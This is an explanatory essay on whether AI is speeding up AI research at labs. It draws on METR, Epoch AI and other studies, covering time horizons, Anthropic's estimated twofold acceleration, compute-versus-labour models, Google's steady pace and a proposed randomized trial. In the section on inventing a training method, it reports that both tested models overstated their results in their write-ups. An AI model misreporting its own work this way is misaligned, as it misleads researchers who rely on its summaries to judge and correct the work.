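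The meaning of "led" also matters. The Decoder reported in the summer that, according to Anthropic, people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That could be true even if Claude led only a quarter of the work. If an engineer chooses a project and Claude then makes 50 smaller choices while carrying it out, the engineer has made about 2% of the decisions but has still led the project.

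Surveying employees may not give a better answer. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In METR's 2025 trial, developers were wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

### Inventing a training method

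In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), outside researchers at Epoch AI tested how well AI can lead research. They asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%.

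Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a researcher who read only the summaries might have thought the work had gone well.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already had information about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle. One task can't show how often models fall short even when they have the idea.

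### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects, using the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data reaching a model for spreadsheets and other tables.

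Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each project, $3,000 to run itself and its subagents, a separate budget for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then acted as conference reviewers and scored Claude's two papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

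The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good questions too early. The one studying personas planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first method, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked and concluded that no such method could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

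A copy of the model also reviewed the agents' drafts and rejected every one, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing course. This suggests that models may be better at recognising weak research than at doing strong research. But since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

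Two papers make a small sample. The graders also helped write the study, had their own preferred answers, and knew that an AI had written the work. But the agents failed in nearly all the same ways when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, so the choice of model and scaffold probably wasn't the main cause of the failures.

A more serious objection is that labs may not need much research of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at frontier labs is open-ended and how much consists of improving a well-defined score. Models already do some of the second kind. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, and had saved researchers several weeks. (Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI left this out of its 81-page system card.)

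### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR measures how quickly models are improving at well-defined work by estimating their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025.

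Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, down from about every seven months. At the earlier rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026. METR used new, harder tasks for the latest measurement, so the comparison with earlier years is rough.

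These are mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check. A 27-hour horizon also means that the model fails half the tasks of that length, and people at a lab would have to identify those failures.

METR also tested models on some tasks that depend more on judgement. When it asked them to design new tests of AI ability, an ordinary part of AI research, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap between how well they write code and how well they choose research may narrow. For now, a lab can more safely give models a long, well-specified job than let them choose what to study.

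### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Models could still greatly speed up research if people chose the questions and AI did most of the rest. The best evidence that this has happened is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

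METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

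Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with the release of Mythos. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the disagreement.

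Anthropic had been less definite in public. In its August risk report, it acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below double and called a higher figure plausible. METR used one of the indicators in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from 2.

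### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, a lab moving at twice its old pace would be moving at 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR is much less sure of this share than of the acceleration itself, and it thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI caused it, because progress also sped up before agents wrote most of the code at any lab. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024.

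Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra divides progress into growth in the computing power used for training and growth in the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each contributes 50 units a year, for a total of 100. If computing power still contributes 50, doubling the total to 200 requires better methods to contribute 150, three times as much as before.

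Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is roughly four to nine times as much. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that some Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain. On these figures, the same company could see a 45-fold rise in code, a tenfold rise in effective labour and a twofold rise in progress.

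Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments didn't also grow faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this, because a company whose researchers work faster has every reason to give them more chips. He uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing})^{0.45}.$$

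Tripling progress would take about 7.4 times as much labour if research computing stayed the same, but only three times as much if research computing also tripled. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. But training computing power is different from the computing power researchers use for experiments. Anthropic's total spending on computing nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, which makes Tadepalli's assumption plausible, though the total includes the cost of serving customers. If Anthropic bought extra chips for research only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also deserves some indirect credit for the progress made with them.

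### Google's steady progress

Google DeepMind's October report is the best evidence against a general speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

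On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI does this without people.

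The two statements can both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep progress steady. Google may also have released models more often without improving them faster, by dividing the same progress among more releases. Or AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks between October and the interview. Kavukcuoglu gave no new measurement, so the October figures remain the better guide to Google's pace.

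Anthropic and Google may differ because Anthropic hands more work to its models. The two labs also use different indexes, and no outside group has published a similar examination of Google. The contrast still shows that a lab can let AI write most of its code without a clear rise in its rate of progress.

### An experiment that would settle it

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, though the speedup could be small or large, and the evidence for other labs is weaker. The contribution of better coding is less clear. METR's 80% figure covers every kind of help from AI, including analysing results and monitoring training runs. Experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI's choice of research questions was probably not the main cause, but they tested only three problems in total.

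A lab could separate these effects by randomly assigning comparable research projects to three groups, with equal staff and computing power:

- The first group would use a coding model from early 2025.
- The second would use the best current model, but only to write and run code for experiments that people had designed.
- The third would let the current model choose experiments as well.

After six months, the lab would train models with each group's improvements and measure how much less computing power they needed to reach the same score. It should use tests that none of the groups had seen, including some that need human graders. The difference between the first two groups would show what better coding contributed, and the difference between the second and third would show the value of letting AI choose.

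METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 was a small step toward such a trial, but its participants all worked on the same program for a few hours instead of choosing among projects over several months. A full trial would be expensive, and researchers who refused to give up their usual tools would bias it, as developers did in METR's second productivity study. A lab with close competitors also has little reason to slow down a third of its projects. Monthly records of research computing, staff time and gains in training efficiency would be a cheaper substitute. Anthropic could let an outside group publish these figures as ratios to their 2024 levels. Readers could then see whether progress had outpaced the growth in chips and staff, and the company wouldn't have to reveal how it trains its models.
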